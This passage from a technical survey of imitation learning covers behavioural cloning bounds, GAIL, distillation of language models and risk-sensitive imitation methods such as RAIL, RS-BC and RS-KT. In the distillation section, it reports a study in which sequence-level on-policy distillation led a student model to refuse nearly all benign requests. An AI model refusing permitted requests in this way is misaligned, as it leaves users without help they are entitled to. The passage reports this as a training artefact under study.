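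The horizon can still enter through $R$ or through the size of the class. A class with a separate rule for every step has $\ln|\Pi|$ proportional to $H$. With unrestricted memory, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows exponentially in $H$, and so can the number of recorded runs needed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with $S$ states there are history-dependent experts for whom $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ runs are too few to match the return probabilities closely, even if the learner knows the dynamics and the reward. The same limit applies to matching the trajectories, which is at least as hard as matching the returns.

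Stochastic experts are also harder to copy. The learner's shortfall then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, and Foster and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon once they normalised the reward. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

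The Hellinger bound is useful for trajectory-level objectives because it covers more than sums of rewards. If each trajectory is given a score between 0 and 1, the expert's and the learner's average scores differ by at most $D_{\mathrm H}$, so their CVaRs at level $\alpha$ differ by at most $R\,D_{\mathrm H}/\alpha$. Behavioural cloning can therefore copy an expert's attitude to risk, provided that the policy class includes the expert's policy, along with any memory it uses.

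### When the expert is outside the class

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without that condition, for example when a Markovian learner imitates a history-dependent expert. They consider the ratio of the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert to that of the best policy in the class. For the log loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to $H$, and it is unbounded if policies in the class can give an expert action almost no probability.

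A simple example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A model generates $H$ binary tokens and has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In a rare context, with probability $1/H$, the correct tokens are all ones, and a higher $\theta$ makes ones more likely. In the common context, the correct tokens are fair coin flips, and a higher $\theta$ slightly biases the model's prediction of each flip. Choosing $\theta=0$ gets the common context exactly right, so the squared Hellinger distance is at most $2/H$. Minimizing log loss nevertheless gives $\theta=1$. Log loss adds up the penalties for wrong predictions at all $H$ tokens in the rare context, which makes up for the context's rarity, while Hellinger distance counts a badly predicted sequence only once.

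For $H=10{,}000$, the squared distance is about 0.0002 at $\theta=0$ and 0.06 at $\theta=1$, some 300 times larger. Yet $\theta=1$ is the exact optimum of the log loss and the best choice by KL, so neither more data nor a better optimiser would help. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) makes the general point that the effect of the horizon depends on the metric.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the per-step loss cannot remove the problem, since every objective that sums losses over steps can lead to a factor of order $H$. A constant factor is possible in principle, but the known method compares every pair of policies in the class. For a class of models with binary tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that achieves a factor of order $\sqrt H$ by giving less weight to a few exceptional trajectories. They also proved, under a standard assumption about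 computational hardness, that no efficient algorithm restricted to returning a model from the class can do better in general.

Asking the expert for advice during training helps in some cases. In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues show that this cannot improve on behavioural cloning in general if the policy class contains the expert and uses the same parameters at every step, but it helps when each step has its own rule. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that sees the expert's policy only in corrupted form. Learning from recordings can then require a number of runs that grows exponentially with the horizon, while feedback on the learner's own runs avoids this.

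### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, matches occupancies directly. The learner practises in the environment, so it finds out where its actions lead, which behavioural cloning never does. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Each round has three steps:

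1. Run the current policy and record the pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $-\ln D(s,a)$, limiting how far it moves.

For a given policy, the best discriminator is $D = d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^E)$. Substituting it into the discriminator's training objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is the sum of their KL divergences from their average. GAIL thus replaces a nonlinear function of the occupancy with a per-step reward, but the reward keeps changing.

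The reward must change as the learner does. Suppose the expert plays $a$ half the time and the learner plays it 20% of the time. Then $D$ is 0.29 for $a$ and 0.62 for $b$, and the rewards are 1.25 and 0.49. If these rewards stayed fixed, the learner would end up playing $a$ every time. With updates, the reward for $a$ falls and the reward for $b$ rises as the learner plays $a$ more often, until the rewards are equal when it plays $a$ half the time. $D$ is then 1/2 everywhere. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) observes, the discriminator is then uninformative, so it cannot be used afterwards to infer what the expert wanted.

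It is equally uninformative when X imitates Y, even though their runs differ. A discriminator given whole runs would detect that Y never produces *ab*, but its output would no longer be a reward for single steps, and X would need memory to respond to it.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of expert runs. On the hardest, which requires a humanoid to walk, GAIL matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL needed about as many environment steps as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a later variant that replaces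 the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a Wasserstein distance between occupancies.

### Convex objectives as games

The same device works for any convex function of the occupancy that one wants to minimise. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, start from the fact that a convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes. With $f^*(\lambda)=\max_{d}\{\lambda\cdot d-f(d)\}$, minimising $f$ becomes a game:

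$$\min_d f(d) = \min_d\max_\lambda\big\{\lambda\cdot d - f^*(\lambda)\big\}.$$

One player picks the cost vector $\lambda$ and the other picks a policy. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda$. The cost player can do well by choosing the gradient of $f$ at the average occupancy of all policies so far. If both players use suitable learning algorithms, the value of $f$ at the average occupancy after $K$ rounds is within a constant times $1/\sqrt K$ of the optimum.

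Zahavy and colleagues also show why one fixed reward is not enough for some objectives, such as maximum entropy. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but these objectives do not.

In the coin example, let $f$ be the squared distance from the occupancy of an expert that plays each action half the time. If the first policy always plays $a$, the gradient gives a reward of −1 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so the second policy always plays $b$. The average of the two policies' occupancies equals the expert's, although neither policy's own occupancy does.

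The average occupancy still has to be turned into a single policy. Choosing one of the two policies at random before each run gives Y, which plays only $a$ or only $b$ within a run. Dividing the average occupancy by the state frequencies, as in the formula for the matching Markovian policy, gives X. Both have $f=0$, but they differ when each run is scored separately. If the expert were Z, which plays both actions in every run, none of Y's runs would resemble the expert's.

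Zahavy and colleagues show that GAIL and several older imitation methods are versions of this game. The guarantee does not cover GAIL, however, because GAIL keeps its latest policy instead of the average. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* argues that algorithms that improve a policy in small steps can use the gradient at the current policy as the reward. If $f$ is not convex, they can still do this but may find only a local optimum. Q-learning would need changes to work this way, because it looks for the best policy under the current reward, and that policy need not be optimal for $f$.

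### Distilling language models

Distillation trains a student language model to behave like a teacher, often a larger one. Because a language model's state is the whole text so far, matching the occupancy at every step is the same as matching the distribution over complete texts. The remaining choices are which divergence to use and how to follow its gradient.

If the texts come from the teacher, the KL divergence from teacher to student again splits into per-token log losses, and distillation is behavioural cloning. Many programs divide each text's loss by its length. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) does so to put long documents and short tool calls on the same scale. Dividing by length changes the trajectory-level objective, because a token in a 10-token answer then counts 100 times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.

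In on-policy distillation the student writes the texts and the teacher scores them, usually by the reverse KL divergence, from student to teacher. For prompt $x$ and text $y$, let

$$g_l = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}{\pi_T(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})}$$

be the student's log-probability for token $l$ minus the teacher's. The sequence-level divergence is the average of $\sum_l g_l$ over the student's texts, and its gradient is

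$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_l \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})\,\Big(g_l+\sum_{k>l}g_k\Big)\Big].$$

A token-level loss keeps $g_l$ and drops the sum over later tokens. It treats the student's texts as fixed, so it ignores how choosing a different token now changes what the student writes next. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the two losses have the same value when summed over the tokens of a fixed-length text, but that the token-level update need not follow the gradient of that value.

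If the reward for token $l$ is $-g_l$, a discount factor of 1 gives the sequence-level gradient and a discount factor of 0 gives the token-level gradient, so the two can differ by a single setting in code. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes using this reward in practice. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead differentiates a loss on each sampled token directly. At a fixed context, this gives the gradient of the token-level reverse KL on average.

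### The true gradient can be the worse one

One might expect the full gradient to work better, since it belongs to the trajectory-level objective. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, found that it often works worse. Given a prefix $c$ and a next token $v$, the dropped terms average to $K(c,v)$, the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after $v$. They prove that the sequence-level update is the same as a token-level update towards a distorted teacher,

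$$\bar\pi_T(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_T(v\mid c)\,e^{-K(c,v)}.$$

The student therefore favours tokens after which its predictions already agree with the teacher's, even if the teacher rarely chooses those tokens. Suppose the teacher refuses a request 17.5% of the time, and the divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations is 1 after the start of a refusal and 5 after the start of an answer. The distorted teacher then refuses 92% of the time.

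Strauss and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The 8-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of them, while token-level training moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student and teacher have little room to differ on them. The same bias towards short, formulaic text may explain why earlier sequence-level training led to repetitive or very short texts.

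The distortion disappears once the student agrees with the teacher everywhere, but that can take a very long time. In a task where the student must find one leaf of a binary tree of depth $L$, Strauss and colleagues prove that the first sequence-level update pushes the student almost entirely towards the wrong first branch. This happens because the teacher and the untrained student both choose at random on that branch, so they agree perfectly there. The student then needs a number of updates exponential in $L^2$ to succeed, whereas with the token-level loss it needs on the order of $L\ln L$.

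The bias helps when the teacher uses several good approaches and the student already tends to use one of them. Sequence-level training then reinforces that shared approach, while token-level training pushes the student toward the approach the teacher uses most, even if it is hard for the student. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this on an arithmetic task.

With several teachers, the bias can persist even at the optimum. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, show that minimising the average forward KL gives an arithmetic mixture of the teachers' distributions over texts, while minimising the average reverse KL gives their normalised geometric mean. The geometric mean loses probability wherever the teachers disagree. Suppose two teachers both give the right first token a probability of 0.9. After that token, they differ enough that the geometric mean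 loses a tenth of its probability at each of the next 50 tokens, but after the wrong one they agree completely. Once normalised, the geometric mean gives the right first token a probability of only about 4%. Di and colleagues treat the initial student as an extra teacher when training penalises departures from it, so the problem can also arise with a single external teacher. Reverse KL has an advantage when one teacher is confident and the others are uninformative, because it preserves more of the confident teacher's preference.

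The direction of the divergence also matters for token-level losses. The forward KL pushes up the score of token $v$ in proportion to $\pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v)$. The reverse KL multiplies its push by $\pi_\theta(v)$, so it hardly affects tokens to which the student gives low probability. With a two-token vocabulary, if the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the forward KL's push on that token is about 100 times stronger than the reverse KL's.

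Strauss and colleagues tested this by teaching a model to use programming interfaces released after it was trained. With forward KL, alone or mixed equally with reverse KL, the student soon named the correct interface as often as the teacher did. Reverse KL alone was much slower. When the student was already fairly competent at a task, reverse KL did as well or better, especially if the teacher was much larger.

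## Imitating an expert's attitude to risk

GAIL matches how often the expert visits each state-action pair, which does not determine the spread of returns. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared 250 runs of GAIL agents with 250 runs of their experts on two simulated robot tasks, a hopping leg and a humanoid. In both, the GAIL agents had very bad runs more often than the experts. Santara and colleagues concluded that GAIL agents are not reliable enough for uses such as robotic surgery and driving.

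### Adding a tail term to GAIL

Let $G_D = -\sum_t \gamma^t \ln D(s_t,a_t)$ be the total reward that GAIL's discriminator $D$ gives the learner in one run. GAIL's learner maximises the mean of $G_D$, plus a bonus for acting randomly. RAIL, which stands for risk-averse imitation learning, keeps the bonus and adds the CVaR:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_D] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_D).$$

(Santara and colleagues state this for costs and allow other increasing functions of $D$ in the second term.) Each round of training has five steps:

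1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Estimate the CVaR of $G_D$ with the shortfall formula and the current budget $b$.
3. Update the discriminator to separate the learner's pairs from the expert's and to lower the CVaR term.
4. Update the policy to raise the mean and the CVaR, limiting how far it moves.
5. Move $b$ a small step towards the VaR.

A run has a low $G_D$ when it looks unlike the expert's runs, whether or not its return is low. RAIL therefore trains the agent more to avoid poor matches with the expert than to avoid low returns.

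Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated tasks, with 18 to 240 expert runs and a separate value of $\lambda$ for each task. They measured the true return, which the learner never saw. The table gives the CVaR of that return at level 0.1, with their costs converted to returns.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
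| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker (two legs) | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL beat GAIL on all five tasks. But each figure averages only the worst five or so of 50 runs, so a single fall can change it a lot. On Walker, even plain GAIL's worst runs were better than the expert's.

The original finding about GAIL is also in doubt. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that the same GAIL code did not produce such poor tails. It points out that these simulated tasks are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the policy. It also identifies an apparent error in RAIL's published discriminator gradient, which replaces a sum over the pairs in a run with a single number.

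RAIL had a better CVaR than the expert on three tasks, by a wide margin on two. That is good for safety, but it does not imitate the expert's attitude to risk. Santara and colleagues say they want low tail risk whatever the expert's preferences are.

### Asking the learner to be no riskier than the expert

Risk-sensitive GAIL does take the expert's preferences into account. Its goal is the highest mean return among policies whose CVaR is at least the expert's:

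$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G_\pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_E).$$

The learner does not know the expert's reward, so an adversary picks the reward $r$ that makes the learner look worst. For a given weight $\lambda$ on the constraint, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi \max_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[G^E_r] - \mathbb{E}[G^\pi_r] + \lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G^E_r) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G^\pi_r)\big)\Big\},$$

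with a penalty that keeps $r$ from fitting accidents in the data. In practice one tries a few values of $\lambda$. The training loop resembles RAIL's, except that the discriminator's update also uses the tail of the expert's runs.

In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary reweights the runs, and each reweighting gives a different occupancy measure. In this form, RAIL compares the learner's reweighted occupancies with the expert's ordinary occupancy, while risk-sensitive GAIL checks whether each of the learner's reweighted occupancies matches one of the expert's reweighted occupancies.

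The three coin-flip policies make the difference concrete. At level 0.5 the adversary can double the probability of a run. The share of action $a$ can then be anything from 0.25 to 0.75 for X, which flips a coin at each step, and anything from 0 to 1 for Y, which repeats its first action. It is always 0.5 for Z, which switches. The ordinary share is 0.5 for all three. Without discounting, and leaving aside the bonus for randomness, these learners incur no penalty:

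| Expert | Under GAIL | Under RAIL | Under risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X, Y, Z | Z | X, Z |
| Y | X, Y, Z | Z | X, Y, Z |
| Z | X, Y, Z | Z | Z |

RAIL treats risk the same way for every expert. Risk-sensitive GAIL uses the expert's risk, but only as an upper limit, so a cautious learner counts as a perfect match for a reckless expert. This suits someone who wants a safe agent, but not someone who wants to predict what the expert would do.

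*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* also proves that ordinary occupancy matching can leave a large gap in risk between the expert and the imitator. When their occupancies are within $\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, their CVaRs can still differ by $\delta/\alpha$, which is $20\delta$ at $\alpha = 0.05$. If the expert has memory, the CVaRs can differ even at $\delta = 0$, as they do for X and Y.

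The experiments used four tasks with added noise and 100 expert runs per task. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the strength of one of the two pushes was random a fifth of the time. In Hopper and Walker, the noise was in the reward. The table gives the CVaR at level 0.3, expressed as a return and averaged over the last 100 policies of each of ten training runs, with 95% intervals.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
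|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL has the best figure in every row, but its interval overlaps RAIL's everywhere except in CartPole. No method came near the expert in Pendulum. Risk-sensitive GAIL's advantage looks stronger when only the ten best policies from each training run are kept, but those policies are selected by the same measure used in the comparison, which favors whichever method fluctuates most. A variant based on Wasserstein distance did worse in CartPole, with a CVaR of 59, possibly because it needs larger networks.

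### Two objections

Lazzati and Metelli raise two objections to both methods. The first is that a mean and one CVaR give little information about a distribution. X has a mean return of 1 and a CVaR of 0.5 at level 0.5, and so does a policy that returns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. But at level 0.25, X has a CVaR of 0 and the other policy has a CVaR of 0.5. A learner that matched only the mean and the CVaR at level 0.5 could replace one policy with the other.

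The second objection is that both methods output Markovian policies, which cannot copy an expert whose actions depend on the reward collected so far, no matter how much data the methods are given.

### Matching the whole return distribution

Lazzati and Metelli propose to match the expert's entire return distribution instead. Let $\eta_\pi$ be the return distribution of policy $\pi$, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps. If the reward is known, the problem is

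$$\min_\pi W(\eta_\pi, \eta_E),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. A distance of $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the variances by at most $4H\varepsilon$, and the CVaRs at every level $\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$.

The last guarantee is weak for small $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a distance of 0.1 allows a CVaR error of 2. This error occurs when a learner matches the expert except in the worst 5% of runs, where it earns 2 less. The average gap between the quantiles is then $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. In a task with 20 steps, a distance of 0.5% of the possible range can therefore mean a CVaR error of 10% of that range. Guaranteeing the CVaR to within 0.1 at this level requires a distance of at most 0.005.

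A stricter metric such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, would control the tail better. However, matching returns in total variation can be as hard as matching whole trajectories, which can take exponentially many recorded runs. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a reward that gives every combination of step, state and action its own decimal place, so that each trajectory has a different return. With 11 states and 6 steps, some tasks still have an expected total variation of at least 0.18 after 99,999 expert runs. Many of the returns in such a task are almost equal. Confusing them adds little to the Wasserstein distance, but it adds as much to the total variation as confusing 0 with 6.

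Unlike risk-sensitive GAIL, this objective is symmetric, so it penalizes the learner as much for doing better than the expert as for doing worse. Lazzati and Metelli give a three-step example that also shows the need for memory. The first step gives no reward and leads to one of two states with equal probability. The second step gives a reward of 1 in one of these states and 0 in the other. Both then lead to the same last state, where the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1. The expert chooses 0 if it has already received 1, and 1 if it has received nothing, so its total reward is always 1.

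A Markovian learner does not know what it has collected. If it takes 0 with probability $q$ in the last state, it finishes with 0 in $q/2$ of its runs, with 1 in half of them and with 2 in the rest. The distance from the expert is

$$\frac{q}{2} + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac12$$

for every $q$. At $q=0$ the learner always finishes with 1 or 2, so it never does worse than the expert, and yet its distance is still 0.5.

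### Why the reward so far is enough

The learner does not need the whole history. Let $g_h$ be the reward collected before step $h$, and let the learner copy the expert's average behaviour for each combination of state, step and collected reward:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s,g) = \frac{P_E(s_h=s,\; g_h=g,\; a_h=a)}{P_E(s_h=s,\; g_h=g)}.$$

Lazzati and Metelli prove that this policy has exactly the expert's return distribution. Their proof applies the argument for matching occupancies to a state that includes the total reward so far. This works because the next total depends only on the current total, state and action, and the total after the last step is the return.

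A policy copied in this way may not match the expert's trajectories. If both coin actions gave a reward of 1/2, the first action could not be inferred from the reward so far, and applying the formula to Y would produce X, although both X and Y would always return 1.

To keep the number of possible totals manageable, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to the nearest multiple of $\theta$. Rounding changes the return of a run by at most $H\theta/2$. This error applies to both the expert's returns and the learner's, so the best policy on the grid is within $H\theta$ of the expert. For $H = 20$ and $\theta = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.2, and the learner must distinguish 2,001 possible totals. By the CVaR bound, rounding alone could then make the learner's CVaR differ from the expert's by up to 4 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

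### RS-BC

RS-BC, or risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, needs only the expert's runs and the reward. It has two steps:

1. For each step, state, rounded total and action, count how many expert runs contain that combination.
2. In each situation, choose each action with the frequency with which the expert chose it there. If the data never show the situation, choose uniformly at random.

This is behavioural cloning with the reward collected so far added to the state. It uses only the rewards of state-action pairs that appear in the data, so recordings that include the rewards are enough.

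With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of expert runs that guarantees a distance of $\varepsilon$ grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{S H^6}{\varepsilon^3}\Big(A + \ln\frac1\delta\Big)\ln\frac1\delta .$$

The best comparable bound for ordinary imitation grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the grid, because a finer grid spreads the same runs over more cells. Lazzati and Metelli suspect that this factor is unavoidable but have not proved it. For two states, two actions, five steps, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound, including its constants, is about 300 billion runs. It shows that the number of runs needed is polynomial, but it is too large to use for planning data collection.

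### RS-KT

RS-KT, which stands for risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions, also needs the transition probabilities. In return, it needs far fewer expert runs:

1. Round the rewards and record what fraction of the expert's runs ended with each total.
2. Among all policies that depend on the state, the step and the rounded total, find the one whose return distribution is closest to these fractions.

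The second step is a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities, at each step, of being in state $s$ with total $g$ and taking action $a$. Linear equations keep these probabilities consistent with the dynamics, and the probabilities at the last step determine the return distribution. The Wasserstein distance is a sum of absolute differences between cumulative probabilities, and extra variables can make it linear. Dividing the resulting probabilities as in the formula for the copied policy gives the policy.

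The number of expert runs that guarantees a distance of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{8H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta .$$

(The paper prints 2 instead of 8, but the grid and accuracy used in its proof give 8.) The numbers of states and actions do not appear because the data only have to determine a distribution over one number. In the example where RS-BC needed 300 billion runs, about 2,950 are enough for RS-KT.

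The computation does depend on the size of the task. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\theta = 0.01$, the linear program has about 1.6 million unknowns.

RS-KT also ignores everything about the expert except the total returns, so its policy may earn the same returns in a completely different way. If an engineer defines a driver's goal as short travel time and leaves out near misses, RS-KT can learn a policy that matches the driver's travel times exactly but drives in a way the driver would never accept. Such omissions affect RS-BC less because it copies the expert's actions in each situation.

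### Simulations

Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 random tasks with random expert policies and drew three datasets for each task. They measured the average Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's return distributions. The main tasks had two states, two actions and five steps.

| Expert and grid | Expert runs | Behavioural cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, $\theta = 0.05$ | 20 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.095 |
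| With memory, $\theta = 0.05$ | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| With memory, $\theta = 0.5$ | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| Markovian, $\theta = 0.05$ | 20 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| Markovian, $\theta = 0.05$ | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

When the expert had memory, ordinary behavioural cloning stopped improving at about 0.07, while the two new methods kept getting closer to the expert. A coarse grid hurt RS-KT much more than RS-BC, and RS-KT then did worse than ordinary behavioural cloning. When the expert was Markovian, ordinary behavioural cloning was the best method throughout because it had less to learn. A practitioner should therefore check whether the expert's actions depend on the collected reward before using the larger state.

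RS-BC beat RS-KT in all of these rows, although the theory favours RS-KT. RS-KT's advantage should appear in large tasks, and Lazzati and Metelli tried one with 300 states and five actions. More data hardly helped RS-BC, which had a distance of 0.169 with 20 expert runs and 0.166 with 10,000. To save time, Lazzati and Metelli computed only RS-KT's estimate of the expert's return distribution and did not run the full method. The error of that estimate fell from 0.169 to 0.043 with 300 runs and to 0.008 with 10,000. Apart from rounding, the error of RS-KT is at most twice the error of the estimate, so it would be at most about 0.09 with 300 runs and 0.02 with 10,000.

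These experts were random policies on small synthetic tasks, and the experiments did not include RAIL or risk-sensitive GAIL. No one has yet tested whether the methods capture a person's caution, and neither method has a version for camera images or other large inputs.

### When nobody knows the reward

Both algorithms assume that someone can write down the expert's reward, which is often the very thing that imitation is supposed to avoid. Without it, the learner would have to match the return distribution under every possible reward:

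$$\min_\pi \max_r W(\eta^\pi_r, \eta^E_r).$$

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amount of data needed is not the obstacle. When the transitions are known, on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ expert runs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution to within $\varepsilon$ under all rewards at once. A policy that best fits these estimates is within $2\varepsilon$ of the expert under every reward.

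The theorem assumes an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that finds that policy by solving the minimisation exactly, but nobody has shown how to build an efficient one. The learner also does not know which reward to add up, so it can no longer rely on the reward so far and must search over all history-dependent policies.

In an intermediate case, the expert's reward is one of $d$ known candidates, and the learner keeps a running total for each. RS-KT needs hardly any more expert runs than before, because the number grows only with $\ln d$. But the number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with $d$. Three candidates with 2,001 grid values each give about 8 billion combinations, so this works only for a few candidates and a coarse grid.

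### Learning the expert's utility function

A matched return distribution belongs to one environment. If a driver's recorded trips all took between 20 and 40 minutes, their distribution says little about how the same driver would choose on a route that takes two hours. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, try instead to recover something that can move with the expert. They assume that the expert maximises

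$$\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$$

for a known reward and an unknown increasing utility function $U$. A concave $U$ describes an expert who avoids risk, and a convex one an expert who seeks it.

An expert who cares about risk in the total reward generally needs to remember the reward so far. In one example, a person chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Many people would gamble if they already had €1,000 but take the €50 if they had nothing. Earlier methods for inferring attitudes to risk mostly assumed that experts were Markovian, acting only on the current state, or worked with simpler models of the environment.

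Demonstrations in a single environment rarely determine $U$. Suppose an expert takes a certain 1 over an even chance of 0 or 3. With the scale fixed at $U(0)=0$ and $U(3)=3$, we learn only that $U(1)$ is at least 1.5, so it could be 1.6 or 2.5. A second environment where the gamble pays 3 with probability 0.7 would distinguish these values. The gamble's expected utility is then 2.1, so an expert with $U(1)=1.6$ would gamble and one with $U(1)=2.5$ would still take the certain 1. In a deterministic environment, we learn nothing about $U$ from demonstrations, because the trajectory with the highest return is optimal under every increasing utility.

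Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can make each intended use fail. Two utilities that fit the same demonstrations may share no optimal policy once the transitions or rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal under one utility can be far from optimal under the other. Demonstrations from more environments reduce the ambiguity, as the second gamble does by splitting the remaining range of $U(1)$ at 2.1. Observing optimal behaviour in every possible environment would determine $U$ completely, but no one can collect such data.

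They give two algorithms, both of which measure how badly a utility fits by how much better the expert could have done under it:

$$C(U) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U(G_\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[U(G_E)].$$

For the expert who took the certain 1, a linear utility has $C = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, while any utility with $U(1) \ge 1.5$ has $C = 0$. CATY-UL adds up $C(U)$ over the environments and accepts a proposed utility if the total is below a threshold. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility that fits:

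1. Start with any increasing utility.
2. Compute the best policy for it in each environment, using the reward so far as part of the state.
3. Lower the utility of returns that this policy reaches more often than the expert, and raise the utility of returns that the expert reaches more often.
4. Restore the fixed end points, the increasing order and a limit on the slope, then repeat from step 2.

In the example, the algorithm starts from a linear utility, under which the best policy gambles and ends on 0 or 3, while the expert always ends on 1. The updates raise $U(1)$ until the certain 1 becomes the better choice. They then stop, so the algorithm returns one of many acceptable utilities.

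To test the assumption about memory, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do for each state, step and amount collected in a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount. This supports including the collected reward in models of human choices, though the sample is small and the choices were hypothetical. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the question listed the amounts separately.

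A learned utility carries over to a new task only if the expert maximises an expected utility, and an expert who maximises CVaR does not. In the two-step gamble, where the first step pays 0 or 2, an expert who maximises CVaR at level 0.5 gambles after a 0. If the first step pays −2 or 0 instead, the same expert takes the safe option after a 0. The first choice requires $U(1)$ to be at most the average of $U(0)$ and $U(3)$, and the second requires it to be at least that average. Both conditions hold only if $U(1)$ equals the average, and a utility with that property predicts neither choice.

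The problem does not show up within a single environment, because the expert behaves there as if its utility were $\min(G, b)$ for the best budget $b$. That budget is 3 in the first version and 1 in the second, so a learner that inferred $\min(G, 3)$ from the first version would wrongly predict that the expert gambles after a 0 in the second.

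## Planning when the score needs the full record of a trajectory

When an objective depends only on the return, the reward collected so far is enough memory. A planner needs more memory when the score compares one run's visits with an expert's, or checks whether a robot spread its time evenly over several rooms, because two runs with the same return can visit very different places. An exact method for such scores enlarges the state to hold everything the score needs, and the main difficulty is how large that state becomes.

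### Paying the score at the end

Mutti and colleagues use the whole history as the state, and each action appends one entry to it. The agent receives zero reward at each step, then $F(\hat d_\tau)$ after the last step. The single-trial objective $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)]$ is therefore an ordinary expected return, which the Bellman recursion can maximize.

The recursion needs a value for each of more than $S^H$ possible histories. With three states and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion state sequences. With two actions per state, there are $6^{20}$ state-action sequences, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

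A score based on visit frequencies does not depend on the order of the visits, so the agent can keep a vector $c$ of visit counts instead:

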